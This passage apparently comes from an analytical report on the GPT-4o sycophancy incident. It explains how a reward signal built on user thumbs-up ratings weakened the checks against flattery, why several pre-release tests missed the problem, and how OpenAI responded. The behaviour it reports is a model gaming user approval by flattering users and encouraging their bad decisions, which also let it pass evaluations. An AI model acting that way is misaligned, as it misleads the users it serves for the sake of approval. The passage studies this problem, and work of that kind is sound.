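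The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also believes that user feedback probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. In some cases OpenAI saw memory increase sycophancy, but it had no evidence that this happens generally.

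Several kinds of test failed to stop the release.

| Test | What happened |
|---|---|
| Standard evaluations on stored prompts | Results generally looked good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Sycophancy evaluation before release | None existed |

OpenAI's safety evaluations focused on direct harm by malicious users, so a model that encouraged a well-meaning user's bad decision could pass them. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data that OpenAI had added as a reward signal in training. If training had taught the model to win approval at the expense of good advice, this would have looked like an improvement in the trial. The experts' doubts were the only warning, and OpenAI released the model despite them, a decision it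 later called wrong.

The incident resembles Williams and colleagues' experiments, in which policies learned harmful behaviour from user feedback while their scores on standard tests barely changed. It is stronger evidence than the experiments that the problem can occur outside the laboratory, but weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment.

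Everyone received the same model in the GPT‑4o sycophancy incident, so it was not a case of individual fitting, although OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, noted that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users. OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promising to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for delaying a launch.
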